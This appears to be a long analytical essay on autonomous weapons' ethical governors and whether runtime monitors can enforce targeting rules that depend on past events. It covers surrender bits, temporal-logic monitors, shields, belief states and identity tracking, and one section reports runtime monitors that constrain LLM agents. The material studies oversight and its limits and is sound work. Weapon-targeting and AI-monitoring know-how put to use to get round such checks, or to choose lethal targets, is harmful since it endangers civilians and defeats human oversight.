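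*Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses the governor as an example of a system whose coded rules apply only after somebody or something has classified the situation. This objection is strongest for the targets of pattern-of-life analysis. If a tank in enemy markings is in view, recognising it may settle most of the question of whether it is a target, and the governor adds a useful check on what else is nearby. If four men are loading a van, the hard part is deciding whether they are fighters, and that decision is made before the governor starts.

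A certainty threshold doesn't remove the difficulty, because its meaning depends on how certainty is measured. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025), a proposal for scoring autonomous weapons in simulation, assumes a minimum classifier accuracy of 88 per cent in its invented engagement. In the earlier example of a town of 10,000 men with 50 fighters, a classifier that was right about 88 per cent of the fighters and 88 per cent of the civilians would flag 44 fighters and 1,194 civilians, so fewer than 4 per cent of the men it flagged would be fighters. A classifier that called every man a civilian would be 99.5 per cent accurate but would find no fighters.

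Arkin, Ulam and Duncan also remarked that the prototype's reasoning engine, a logic interpreter written in Lisp, was not essential and that others could replace it with a more sophisticated one. A temporal logic engine, which can express conditions such as "has not fired since surrendering", would be an obvious candidate. But it would need a sequence of past events, and the blackboard supplies only the latest set of assertions. Replacing the engine would therefore let the governor consider past behaviour only if engineers also changed how the evidence generator stores and updates its evidence.

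### A mission plan that remembers the robot's own progress

Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022), from the US Naval Postgraduate School and its industry partners, started from the mission instead of the single attack. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* represents a mission as a finite state machine, a diagram of states with rules for moving between them. Each state is a goal, such as searching an area or taking a sample. The robot can leave a goal in three ways. "Succeed" normally leads to the next goal, "fail" marks an irrecoverable failure and often leads to an abort, and "constraint" applies when the robot recognises that continuing would break an ethical rule.

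The group had tested earlier versions of its control methods on underwater robots at sea. For the later work it wrote a mission ontology, a formal vocabulary of missions, goals, vehicles and constraints from which software can draw logical conclusions. The ontology records which goals each vehicle can execute and which violations it can recognise before they happen. A program can then prove before the mission starts that no path through the plan leads a vehicle to break a constraint. A constraint can require a vehicle to consult a human commander before it uses lethal force.

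A plan of this kind records some past events, which the governor's blackboard does not. If the robot can reach the "take sample" goal only after a successful search, its position in the plan shows that the search took place. Planners could delay an attack in the same way, for instance by placing a goal of 48 hours' observation before any goal that involves force. The robot's position would then show that it had watched for 48 hours, but not whether a family had entered the house during that time, unless the planners had added a separate branch for that event.

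The proofs also depend on what people have entered about the vehicle. Brutzman and colleagues assume that a robot can interpret its surroundings well enough to recognise an imminent breach, and their model leaves the signs of a breach to be worked out separately. If an engineer records that a drone can identify civilians when it can't, the proof remains valid but the mission may still kill them. The work can guarantee that the robot carries out its tasks in an approved order, which helps hold commanders and programmers responsible, but it doesn't cover the past behaviour of the people the robot watches.

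### Readiness levels and DARPA's ASIMOV programme

Arkin, Wagner and colleagues later set out a plan, in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, for grading weapons by "autonomy readiness levels" so that commanders would know how far they could trust a weapon in a particular use. Arkin's publication list, *Ronald Craig Arkin*, places the paper at a robotics workshop in Los Angeles in August 2025. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, paid for the work, and two of its four authors were at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin.

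The method breaks the claim that the weapon acts ethically into smaller claims until testers can check each one against what they observe in a simulation. The resulting grade has a number for legal compliance, where 0 means the proposed use is illegal and 1 means it meets the minimum a military lawyer has defined. Letters can follow the number for anything beyond what the law requires, such as extra effort to spare civilians. The grade combines the difficulty of the mission, the weapon's documented capabilities and its behaviour across many simulated variants.

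To illustrate the plan, Arkin and colleagues reuse the 2009 convoy, with the same hospital and taxi. The case again begins after the drone has "encountered and discriminated" the enemy vehicles, but the apartment building is now only "potentially" heavily populated. A week of observation could help establish how many people are usually home at that hour. The plan lists "context reasoning" among the things testers should observe, which could in principle cover a target's past. The paper presents a method but no test results.

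The plan closely follows DARPA's ASIMOV programme. In its January call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), DARPA asked for ways to measure both how ethically difficult a mission is and how ready a weapon is to perform it. DARPA planned 24 months of work in two phases. The programme does not build weapons. In December 2024 DARPA (2024) announced seven contractors, including Lockheed Martin, the software company Kitware and the University of New South Wales. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible".

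Few results have been published so far. DARPA's programme page, *ASIMOV*, sets out aims but gives no findings. Arkin's list includes an April 2026 paper by the same four authors on quantifying ethical difficulty. The most complete test results are in *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark by Kitware staff and partners. They acknowledge DARPA funding without naming ASIMOV, but they use ASIMOV's readiness levels and five principles, so their work very probably came from the programme.

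Diller and colleagues tested a simulated quadcopter that flies to an area named in an intelligence report, searches it and reports targets such as a mobile radar. They ran it in 215 configurations across 12 levels of ethical difficulty. The drone classified military and civilian objects well and usually accomplished its mission. But it did poorly at refraining from marking targets near bystanders, even in easy configurations, and a test of recognition alone would have missed this. The team concluded that the drone should not be deployed where civilians are likely to be present.

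A drone can score higher on the benchmark by failing a test. In the worked example, a drone faces tests of difficulty 30, 50 and 80 in each of two runs. Its score for each run is the difficulty of the easiest test it passed, and its confidence is the share of all tests passed. It passes every test in one run, scoring 30, and fails only the easiest in the other, scoring 50. Its average score is 40, with 83 per cent confidence. A drone that passed every test in both runs would average 30 with 100 per cent confidence, so a commander who looked only at the scores would prefer the drone that failed a test.

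The tested drone did use a little history. Before engaging, it required sightings from several viewpoints and the same label in consecutive frames. This guards against a momentary misreading of an image and makes it more likely that an object labelled as a radar is one. It would not protect a man whom the software consistently mislabels as a fighter, because the wrong label would also repeat from frame to frame.

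Under DARPA's call, ASIMOV was to measure how weapons reason about an engagement, but not how well their software detects and classifies objects. REBAR can therefore replace the drone's vision with perfect information about the scene to test its reasoning separately. Pattern-of-life judgements do not fit neatly into either category, because a system can detect every man and vehicle correctly and apply the law of war correctly to combatants, yet still be wrong about whether the men it detected are combatants.

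The same simulators could test that step. Engineers could stage pairs of missions that end in an identical scene after different pasts, and check whether the weapon's decision changes when it should. For example, the van could come from the market in one mission and from the site of a bombing in the other. Diller and colleagues list the direction of approach, the degree of concealment, and the density and proximity of civilians as the settings for their experiment, all of which describe the scene during the mission.

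## What a check on the current state can express, and what added memory changes

Two missions that end in the same scene after different pasts would expose any governor that reads only the present, because such a program cannot pass both tests. The proof is short. Let a history, h, be everything that has happened up to now, and let last(h) be the current state, meaning all the facts that the check reads. Let V(h) be the correct verdict, permit or block, and let C(s) be the check's answer when it reads state s. Suppose that two histories end in the same state but deserve different verdicts:

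last(h₁) = last(h₂), but V(h₁) ≠ V(h₂)

The check reads the same state both times, so C(last(h₁)) = C(last(h₂)). The correct verdicts for the two histories differ, so the check is wrong about at least one of the histories.

Better rules can't fix this, since the proof assumes nothing about how the check uses the state. Choosing at random doesn't fix it either. A check that permits the attack with probability p errs with probability p where it should block and 1 − p where it should permit, so the two error probabilities add up to 1. Randomness can help when a mistake can be reversed, but a fatal attack can't be. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, consider a robot lost in an office building where many corridors look alike. If it always does the same thing in places that look the same, it can go round in circles. An occasional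 random turn may free it, and it can recover from a wrong one.

The proof still allows a cautious default, in which the check blocks an attack whenever some possible past would make it unlawful. The check then errs only by blocking lawful attacks. But an innocent past is almost always possible for four men loading a van, so the check would block nearly every attack that pattern-of-life analysis is meant to support. People who think such attacks are too dangerous anyway might welcome that, but a force that wants to carry them out has to give the check some access to the past.

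### One bit for surrender, seven for a week of nights

Engineers can do this by adding memory variables to the state. The general method is familiar from work on shields, programs that stop a learning agent from taking unsafe actions. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, pair the state of the world, s, with the state of a monitor, m. At each step the monitor computes its new state from its old one and the latest observation:

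mₜ = u(mₜ₋₁, sₜ)

The check then takes both s and m as input. The proof above still applies to the enlarged state and gives a test of whether the memory is sufficient: whenever two histories leave the same s and m, the same verdict must be correct for both.

Surrender needs very little memory. A man is protected now if he is surrendering now, or if he was protected a moment ago and isn't fighting again now. With P for protected, S for surrendering and F for a hostile act or an attempt to escape, the rule is:

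Pₜ = Sₜ ∨ (Pₜ₋₁ ∧ ¬Fₜ)

The program has to carry only one bit, P, from each step to the next. Arkin's algorithm had no step for withdrawing protection, and F adds one. In this example, a man surrenders in the second minute and fires in the fourth.

| Minute | Surrendering now | Fighting now | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | no | no | yes |
| 4 | no | yes | no |
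| 5 | no | no | no |

In minutes 3 and 5, a camera shows the same thing, a man who is neither surrendering nor fighting. Only the stored bit lets the check classify him as protected in minute 3 but not in minute 5.

A rule about repetition needs more memory. Suppose a force treats a house as suspicious if armed men entered it on at least five of the last seven nights. The program can keep one bit for each night, set to 1 if armed men entered. Each morning it drops the oldest bit, adds the newest and counts the ones.

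A program that stores only the count cannot apply the rule reliably, because two weeks with the same count can require different answers the next day. If armed men came on the first five nights and stayed away on the last two, the record is 1111100. If they stayed away on the first two nights and came on the other five, it is 0011111. Both weeks meet the rule. After one more quiet night, the records become 1111000 and 0111110, and only the second still meets it.

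*Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) takes the same approach to physical motion. A shield has to compare several successive positions to limit a machine's acceleration, and the paper derives the memory the shield needs from the number of positions it compares.

Seven bits for each of 10,000 houses take up less than 9 kilobytes. Collecting them is much harder than storing them, because somebody has to watch each door every night. If the camera was elsewhere on two of the nights, the program also needs a way to record "unknown", and its designers have to decide how to count it. Counting an unwatched night as quiet is cautious when the rule helps to justify an attack, but reckless when the rule is used to check whether a family has come home.

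### Writing rules about the past

Programmers don't have to work out the memory for each rule by hand if they write the rules in past-time temporal logic, a formal language for statements about a sequence of events. It adds operators such as "previously", "at some time in the past", "always in the past" and "since" to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". The surrender rule can be written with "since", as "the man has not fought since he surrendered".

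Havelund and Roşu (2002), in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, showed how to turn any such statement automatically into a monitor, a program that follows a sequence of events and checks each step. They were building tools to test NASA's software. Their method depends on the fact that, in this language, the truth of each statement now can be computed from the present facts and the truth of its parts one step earlier. For "A since B", the rule is that either B is true now, or A is true now and "A since B" was true at the previous step. With "not fighting" as A and "surrendering" as B, this is the formula for P.

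One of their examples makes a good targeting rule. Whenever p becomes true, q must have been true at some earlier time, and "r or s" must not have stopped being true since then. Let p mean that the drone is attacking, q that an analyst has confirmed who the target is, and r and s that the first or second camera has the target in view. The rule then requires that, when the drone starts attacking, an analyst has already confirmed the target and the cameras have not lost him since.

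The monitor splits this rule into nine parts, counting the whole rule as one of them. It evaluates them from the simplest part up to the whole rule, keeping nine bits for the present step and nine for the previous step. If the whole rule is false, it reports a violation. These 18 bits are enough however long the flight lasts.

The rule nevertheless has a gap. If neither camera has the man in view when the analyst confirms him, the cameras cannot lose sight of him, so the condition holds. A camera could later find a different man, and a monitor applying the rule correctly would let the drone attack him, although the rule's author meant to prevent this.

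The language has similar operators that give different verdicts in hard cases. If a man waves a white cloth while still shooting, he counts as protected at that moment under "since" because he is surrendering. Havelund and Roşu also define an "interval" operator, which would deny him protection because he is fighting. The "interval" version fits the law better because surrender protects only people who refrain from hostile acts.

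Another choice is how to treat the time before the record begins. The ordinary "since" is false if no surrender appears in the record. A weaker version is also true if the man has not fought at any point in the record. It would protect a man who surrendered before the drone arrived, along with everyone else who has not been seen fighting. This is close to the legal presumption that a person whose status is in doubt is a civilian. It would be far too broad for soldiers in enemy uniform, because an attacker may lawfully target them even while they rest.

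The first step of a record has no earlier step, so Havelund and Roşu evaluate "previously" there by assuming that the past was the same as the present. That is reasonable for a computer program that was already running, but it could do serious harm in a targeting rule. If the seven-night rule used "previously" for each earlier night, and armed men entered the house on the first night of the watch, the monitor would count visits on the six nights before as well. That single visit would satisfy the rule at once, and the rule would stay satisfied for the next two nights, even if nobody came.

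### What a monitor can enforce by stopping the system

Havelund and Roşu's monitor reports violations, but a governor has to prevent them. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) identified which rules a monitor can enforce if it only watches a system's steps and halts the system when the next step would break a rule. Such a monitor has no information about what the system will do later or would have done in other circumstances. Schneider showed that it can enforce only what computer scientists call safety properties, which are rules that forbid some identifiable bad event. A system breaks such a rule at a definite moment, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation.

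"Safety" is a technical term here and does not mean that the rule protects people. For example, "Never return to base with unused weapons" is also a safety property.

Schneider's main example is a rule that forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs one bit to record whether the program has read a file, much like the bit for surrender. Basin and colleagues (2012) note that access rules based on a user's past actions belong to the same enforceable class. So halting is compatible with history-dependent rules, provided the monitor has the memory to record the relevant history. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) describes the favourable case as one in which past and present behaviour determine whether the system complies, so the monitor can decide about each action as it occurs.

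A monitor can enforce the rule "Never fire at a person who has surrendered and has not fought since" because it can block the forbidden shot. It can't enforce "Friendly forces must eventually take prisoner everyone who surrenders" because no finite record can show that soldiers have broken that rule. However long a man has waited, they may still come for him tomorrow. Schneider gives a similar example of a shop that must deliver whatever a customer has paid for. A monitor can stop the shop from doing anything else after payment, but it can't make the shop deliver.

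Adding a deadline such as "within two hours" turns the rule into a safety property, because the failure can be identified once the deadline passes. But the monitor still cannot enforce the rule. It can halt the drone but cannot stop time from passing, and grounding the drone would not bring the soldiers any sooner. Schneider points out that some safety properties are unenforceable for this reason. The same limit affects rules about bystanders. A monitor can stop a drone from launching a missile, but if a child walks into the courtyard while the missile is in flight, the monitor may be unable to prevent the strike.

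Other important rules cannot be judged from one mission. If a strike decision must not depend on the target's religion, checking compliance requires comparing what the system did with what it would have done if the target had belonged to another faith. Schneider makes this argument about information leaks in computers, where the question is also how one value varies with another across possible runs. Even a year of video shows only what happened, so testers would have to run the system on matched cases before deployment.

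Monitors that can do more than halt a system can enforce more rules. The shields in *Follow the STARs* (2025) override an agent's actions and cover a wider class of rules, including requirements that something eventually happen. A governor of this kind could make the drone call for a capture team, but the capture would still depend on the team arriving.

Whether a strike is acceptable can also depend on the risk already taken. Suppose a commander accepts at most a 10 per cent chance that a mission will kill a civilian, and each of two possible strikes carries an independent 6 per cent chance. Either strike alone is within the limit, but both together carry about 11.6 per cent. The drone may therefore carry out the second strike only if it has not carried out the first, even if the scene below is identical in both cases. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and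 colleagues, 2026) uses a small model to make the same point about shields, most of which have no memory.

They also prove that memory cannot fully solve this problem. Suppose an agent ends up in one of two situations with equal probability, and in each it can choose an action that is certain to end badly. The probability of a bad outcome may be at most 50 per cent. An agent that would choose the bad action in only one of the situations is within this limit, but an agent that would choose it in both is not. The shield has information only about the situation that came up, and the history is the same for both agents. It must therefore either block some acceptable plans or let some unacceptable ones through.

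### Monitors with memory in 2025 and 2026

Programs that enforce rules about the past already work well where computers record every relevant event. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one built for language models that handle customer service. A typical rule requires the model to confirm a customer's identity before opening an order. The program keeps a list of the model's earlier actions and their results, checks whether each proposed action would break a rule, and makes the model try again if it would. In tests on simulated shop and airline tasks, compliance with the rules rose from 77.4 to 100 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 per cent for GPT-5. The models also completed slightly more tasks.

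The perfect scores depend on the setting. Every action by the model passes through the program, and the shop's database shows definitively whether an order belongs to a customer. A drone's governor has similar access to the drone's own actions, but it must rely on cameras and analysts for information about what the people below are doing.

*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens when rules depend on a camera. It places its design in the tradition of the ethical governor, though its machine is a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells. The centre cell is off limits unless a sign turns green. The sign turns green when the arm pushes the cube to a check-in cell, but turns red if the cube has already passed through the centre. Two runs can therefore reach the check-in cell under the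 same yellow sign and get opposite results, because the rule depends on a stored fact about where the cube has been.

The rules raised the share of runs in which the arm kept the cube out of forbidden cells from about 11 per cent to 64.7 per cent. When Waldner and colleagues replaced the robot's perception with the true positions from the simulator, the figure rose to 93 per cent, so most of the remaining failures came from errors in perception. One rule required the arm to push the cube out of the centre if it was there. The program applied this rule 129 times, but in 68 of them the cube was not in the centre.

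A safety margin of 4 centimetres around the cube raised compliance from 64.7 to 88.7 per cent. The margin works for errors of position because a cube that is nearly in a forbidden cell is physically close to it. It has no obvious equivalent for checking whether a man surrendered ten minutes ago.

Waldner and colleagues also gave the robot an advantage that a drone would not have, because they took the stored fact about the cube's past from the simulator, so it was always correct. If the program had worked it out from the camera, a momentary mistake could have stayed in memory for the rest of the run. The surrender bit has the same weakness. Suppose that each minute there is a 1 per cent chance that the software misclassifies a surrendered man's gesture as a hostile act, and that these errors are independent. Over an hour in which he sits quietly, the chance that he loses his protection is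 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45 per cent. A check without memory would not carry the false alarm into the next minute, but it would not carry the surrender forward either. Designers could require several hostile readings in a row before clearing the bit, but the system would then react more slowly to a man who really has started shooting.

### A probability in place of the record

A stored bit treats the past as certain, but observers are often unsure what they saw. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a way to carry that uncertainty forward. Their robot keeps a belief state, a list of the possible states of the world with a probability for each. After an action a and an observation o, it computes its new belief in each state s′:

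b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | a, b)

The sum gives the chance that the world has moved into s′. The program then raises or lowers that chance according to how likely the observation is in s′, and rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

In their example, a robot stands in a row of four cells. The third is its goal, and the other three look the same. At first, the robot is equally likely to be in any of those three. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west, and it doesn't find the goal. The probabilities are now 10 per cent for the first cell and 45 per cent each for the second and fourth. After another unsuccessful move east, the probability for the fourth cell rises to about 74 per cent. The robot now has a good idea of where it is, even though all three of its observations were identical.

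Kaelbling and colleagues call the belief state a "sufficient statistic" for the past, meaning that the full record would add no information about where the robot is now. A governor might therefore not need a week of video, because it could store a few probabilities and update them with each new observation from the drone. These probabilities would also be more useful than a label alone, because a system that represents its own uncertainty can look again before it acts.

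The result holds only if the robot's model lists every possible state and specifies how the world moves between them and how likely each observation is in each state. If the list is incomplete, the probabilities may leave out information that someone later needs.

Suppose a program estimates whether a house is a bomb workshop or an ordinary home, and starts by treating the two as equally likely. It treats a van calling at night as twice as likely if the house is a workshop. After three such visits, the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of a workshop, a probability of about 89 per cent. The result would be the same whether the three visitors were all women or all men, because the program's model treats women as equally likely to arrive at a workshop and at a home.

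An informant then reports that a midwife may live there. Suppose that a night visitor to a midwife is a woman nine times in ten, compared with three times in ten under the other two explanations. The midwife explanation would become 27 times as likely relative to the other two if all three visitors were women, and 343 times less likely if all three were men. The stored 89 per cent is the same in both cases, so the program cannot make this correction from its belief state. The original proof applies again, with the belief state in place of the current scene. Analysts who had kept the video could go back and look at the visitors, but those who had kept only the probability could not, even though it had been calculated correctly.

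Keeping the video makes it possible to correct the model later, but only if the camera recorded the relevant detail and someone thinks to look for it. Whether designers could list all the relevant facts in advance is a separate question.

### Losing track of who is who

Each memory variable also has to stay attached to the right person. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) uses monitors that can apply a rule to each object separately, for example that any irreversible action on an object needs earlier approval for that same object. This is easy in software, where a file or a customer's order has a unique identifier, but a man in drone video has none, and he may enter a crowded market, change his clothes or swap cars under a roof.

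Small hourly errors add up quickly. Suppose that the observers have a 95 per cent chance of keeping the right identity through each hour, that the hours are independent, and that nobody corrects a mistake once it has happened. After n hours, the chance that they are still following the right man is 0.95ⁿ:

- after 8 hours, about 66 per cent
- after 24 hours, about 29 per cent

To have a 90 per cent chance after a full day, they would need to get each hour right about 99.6 per cent of the time. For the same chance after a full week, they would need more than 99.9 per cent.

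The 95 per cent is an assumption, and real errors would not come at a steady rate. Observers can easily keep track of a man asleep in a house with one door, but they may confuse two men of similar build who leave a wedding together. They can also recover from an error, for instance if an informant or a phone signal confirms where the right man is. But if they rely on his gait or his car to find him again, they may settle on the wrong man and make everyone more confident in the mistake.

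Swapping two people's labels does more damage than losing track of one of them. If the system detects that it has lost track of a man who surrendered, it can mark the identity of everyone nearby as unknown and hold its fire. If it swaps his label with another man's and doesn't detect the error, it protects the other man and treats the one who surrendered as an enemy who never did. The governor will then permit an attack on a protected man, even though the stored bits and the rule may both be correct.

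Rules about places avoid much of this problem. Under the seven-night rule, observers must recognise the house, which stays at the same coordinates, and see that the people entering are armed, but they don't need to know whether the same people come each night. However, the rule supports a conclusion only about the house. A man who leaves it at dawn may be one of the armed visitors, a member of the family or a neighbour who stayed the night.

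## Whether the relevant past can be specified in advance

The author of the seven-night rule has to decide, before the watch begins, that armed visitors are worth recording. The program then discards everything else, including what the visitors carried and who let them in. If one of those details turns out to matter, the program cannot recover it. This is the basis of a general objection to memory variables:

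1. A program with limited memory keeps only the kinds of fact that its designers chose.
2. A past act often becomes relevant because of some other fact, which comes to light later.
3. So for any list fixed in advance, two pasts can match on every listed item and still call for different verdicts once the later fact is known.

Suppose a program records where people go and whom they meet. A shepherd crosses a road near the same culvert most mornings, and the program stores the crossings. Ten days later, a prisoner says that his group's lookout marked the road for bombers with a pile of three stones. It now matters whether the shepherd ever stacked stones, but the program recorded only his movements and meetings, and few designers would have thought to make it record stone-stacking too.

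The argument shows that no list is perfect, but not how often a good list would fail. All three steps would hold even for a list that failed once in a thousand cases.

The relevant past is easier to specify in advance for some legal questions than for others. Lawyers have already identified many of the facts that change a person's status, such as surrender, and designers can build them into a system. But the evidence is open-ended, because almost anything a person does could, in some circumstances, help to show whether he belongs to an armed group.

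Even the legally relevant facts can be hard to settle in advance. Schieman (2022), in *LAWS and the Law*, argues that applying one rule usually means reconciling it with other rules and with past cases. Schieman's example is unmarked civilian vehicles that collect the wounded. Rules of engagement have often let soldiers attack them, because the treaty protects marked medical vehicles and fighters have used unmarked ones to recover weapons and intelligence after a battle. Yet a driver who has come only for the wounded is doing what the treaty was written to protect. A designer who stored only whether the vehicle carried a red cross would leave out the driver's purpose.

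### The frame problem

Artificial intelligence researchers met a version of this difficulty in 1969, when John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to describe the effects of actions in formal logic. They found that they had to state what each action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. This is the original, narrow form of the frame problem. If a robot moves a cup, for example, a programmer cannot conclude by logic alone that the walls are still the same colour. With 100 possible actions and 1,000 facts about a room, the programmer might need nearly 100,000 statements, each saying that a particular action does not change a particular fact.

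The problem largely disappears under a default rule that every fact stays as it was unless something is known to change it. The surrender bit already works this way.

Philosophers use the same name for the broader problem of how to find the facts that bear on a decision without examining every fact. Daniel Dennett illustrated it in 1984 with three robots. The first has to fetch its spare battery from a room that contains a time bomb. The battery and the bomb are on the same wagon, and the robot pulls the wagon out without realising that this brings the bomb too. The second robot works out the consequences of every action and is still calculating when the bomb goes off. The third sorts consequences into relevant and irrelevant, and spends its time listing the thousands it is ignoring.

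Briggs, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, applies the story to ethical governors. He imagines a robot whose only moral rule forbids it to knock down a tower of soda cans that doesn't belong to its operator. The robot refuses an order to knock down someone else's red tower, but it drives through the tower when it is placed in front of it and told to go straight. A programmer can add a rule about driving forward, but the operator can then topple a neighbouring tower onto the red one, and each new ability the robot gains creates more ways to knock the red tower down.

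The operator's best trick is to tell the robot that the tower's owner gave him the tower just before the experiment. The cans would look the same whether or not this were true, because ownership depends on an earlier event that the robot did not see. If the robot believes him, it destroys the tower. Briggs then considers a robot that distrusts its operator after any forbidden order, and finds that it becomes useless as soon as an honest user mixes up two towers. He concludes that the robot has to estimate what the speaker believes and intends.

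An analyst faces the same problem with an informant. Briggs offers a thought experiment without measurements, and sees no reason in principle why engineers couldn't solve these problems. But his example shows that a perfect rule is of little use to a machine that cannot identify which facts make the rule apply.

### Beliefs and intentions in a house search

In "Robotic Warfare", a chapter of *Robot Ethics* (2012), edited by Lin, Abney and Bekey, Marcello Guarini and Paul Bello discuss the move from battlefields without civilians to places full of them. Where there are no civilians, a machine may be able to rely on uniforms and vehicle types. Among civilians, it has to attribute beliefs and intentions to people, because two people can make the same movement for opposite reasons.

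For example, suppose that during a search for weapons in a family's house, a man sees armed figures come through the door and runs to a cupboard. He may be going for a rifle, his identity papers or a hiding child. If thieves in stolen uniforms robbed the house next door the night before, he may believe that the searchers are thieves, and even if he picks up a rifle, he may mean only to defend his family. He could still be dangerous, but his motive bears on whether he is an insurgent and whether shouting the right words would make him put the rifle down. A searcher who did not know about the robbery would probably misread him, and so would a program whose list of relevant events covered only the man's own past.

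Guarini and Bello discuss this under the heading of "isotropy", a term from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Reasoning is isotropic if any fact a person knows could bear on any conclusion. Reasoning about motives is isotropic. A robbery, a power cut or a wedding could each explain why a man ran, and nobody could list every such event in advance.

The chapter also has a section called "A Suggestion for Taming Isotropy", so it evidently treats the difficulty as reducible. Soldiers act without considering everything they know, and they are often right. Isotropy is therefore a stronger objection to a fixed list than to machines in general. A machine that could search a large store of background knowledge when a puzzle came up would handle isotropy better than one with twenty memory variables.

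### Suchman on categories that help to create targets

The objection so far assumes that there is a fact about who is a fighter, which the list may fail to capture. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman goes further in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*, arguing that systems for recognising enemies help to produce the enemies they are said to find.

Suchman distinguishes between hitting what the crew aimed at and aiming at the right person. The first is no evidence of the second, but she argues that advocates of automated targeting treat improvements in the first kind of accuracy as improvements in the second. She also recalls a distinction from the 1980s debate over US missile defence, between showing that a system meets its specification and showing that the specification fits real conditions. An engineer can prove that a monitor applies the seven-night rule correctly without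 any evidence that five nights of armed visitors reliably indicate a military site.

Suchman's main example is Project Maven, which the US Defense Department announced in April 2017. Its initial task was to label objects in drone video so that software could learn to detect and classify them and raise alerts. Such software needs a set of labels before it can be trained, and those labels determine what analysts can later search for. Suchman also quotes Letitia Long, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, who compared intelligence work to searching an ocean for an object that "might or might not be a fish". In Suchman's view, the comparison wrongly implies that analysts will recognise the object for what it is once they find it.

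Categories could create targets through the choice of where to look. Suppose two districts contain equal numbers of fighters, and every five hours of drone surveillance in either district turn up one suspect. Commanders give 90 of their first 100 hours to the northern district and 10 to the southern one. They record 18 suspects in the north and 2 in the south. If they divide the next 100 hours in proportion to the suspects found, the north gets 90 hours again. The records now make the north look nine times as dangerous, and more surveillance under the same policy will keep giving that impression.

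Once analysts class a man as a suspect, they may record his visitors as associates, while a neighbour with the same visitors has no file. *Targeting from a Distance* describes social network analysis, the mapping of such contacts, as a technology that is "co-constituting the worlds it studies". Suchman also draws on Jon Lindsay's study of a special operations task force he belonged to in Iraq's Anbar province. By Lindsay's account, the targeting process reinforced the unit's narrow view of the area and its preference for raids. The unit produced the targets expected of it at the expense of working with the people who mattered locally.

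Suchman's argument makes the relevance problem harder. The users of an incomplete list will struggle to discover its gaps from their mistakes if the list also determines what they record and whom they count as an enemy afterwards.

Her evidence consists mostly of other scholars' case studies and an analysis of official language, so it cannot show how often the effect leads to a wrongful strike. Some targets, such as people firing a mortar, exist whatever anyone calls them. Her claim that automated analysis "can only serve to exacerbate" discriminatory and indiscriminate targeting is too strong, because the same software that labels vehicles could warn a crew about children in a courtyard. Whether it does more harm than good depends on what the labels are, who acts on them and whether anyone checks the results against independent evidence.

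### Arkin's comparison with fallible soldiers

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin argues that machines should be compared with real soldiers, though he has never claimed that machines would be perfect. He cites a 2006 survey of troops in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office, in which about 10 per cent of soldiers and marines reported mistreating noncombatants and 17 per cent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. He argues that a robot would feel no anger and could hold its fire when unsure, because it has no need to protect itself.

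Heller (2023) extends the argument to the biases that psychologists have found in human judgement. He expects autonomous weapons to eventually comply with the law of war better than soldiers do.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that one possible error disqualifies a machine. It turns the relevance objection into a question about error rates. But most of Arkin's evidence concerns soldiers who abuse people in anger or fear, and an analyst who misreads a week of footage may be calm. Arkin's more relevant example is "scenario fulfillment", or confirmation bias under stress. He suggests that it contributed to the US warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and says that robots need not have this weakness.

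A program with a fixed list of explanations can make a similar mistake without any stress. When designers left midwives out of the program's list of explanations for night visits, they ruled out what could have been the right explanation before the first observation. Arkin himself lists better discrimination between combatants and noncombatants, the judgement at issue here, among the "daunting problems" that remain.

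Schieman points out that soldiers who break the law usually understand what it requires, whereas a machine may not yet understand it. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to Heller, grants that human decision-making has limits but rejects treating humans and autonomous weapon systems (AWS) as competitors. For pattern-of-life analysis, the realistic comparison is often between analysts who use software and analysts who don't. *Robots and Respect* defends a ban on AWS with moral objections that would hold even if the error rate were lower, though it concedes that these objections are weaker than critics have sometimes claimed.

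### Analysts also leave things out

Human analysts record only what they think is relevant, and the commander who reads their log depends on that choice much as a governor depends on its memory variables. The relevance objection therefore applies to any handover where a short record replaces what someone saw. Logs from actual strikes show how much can be lost this way.

People have some advantages over a program before the handover. An analyst who hears about the pile of stones can start watching for stones at once, rewind the video, or try to remember whether she saw any. Her memory may mislead her, particularly if she already suspects the shepherd, but a program with no entry for stones has no record of them to check.

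Different analysts also tend to leave out different details. If three analysts each have an independent 30 per cent chance of ignoring a detail, the chance that all three ignore it is 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent. Three copies of one program will all ignore it or all record it. The analysts' advantage shrinks if they have had the same training and fill in the same form. A programmer who discovers an omission, however, can correct every copy overnight, which no one can do with analysts.

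### Using the past only to block attacks

Designers could also limit the damage from an incomplete list by letting stored facts block an attack but never justify one. Let A be true if the attack passes every test on the current situation and a human has authorised it, and let B be true if the memory contains a reason to hold fire, such as an earlier surrender or a family entering the house. The rule is:

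permit = A ∧ ¬B

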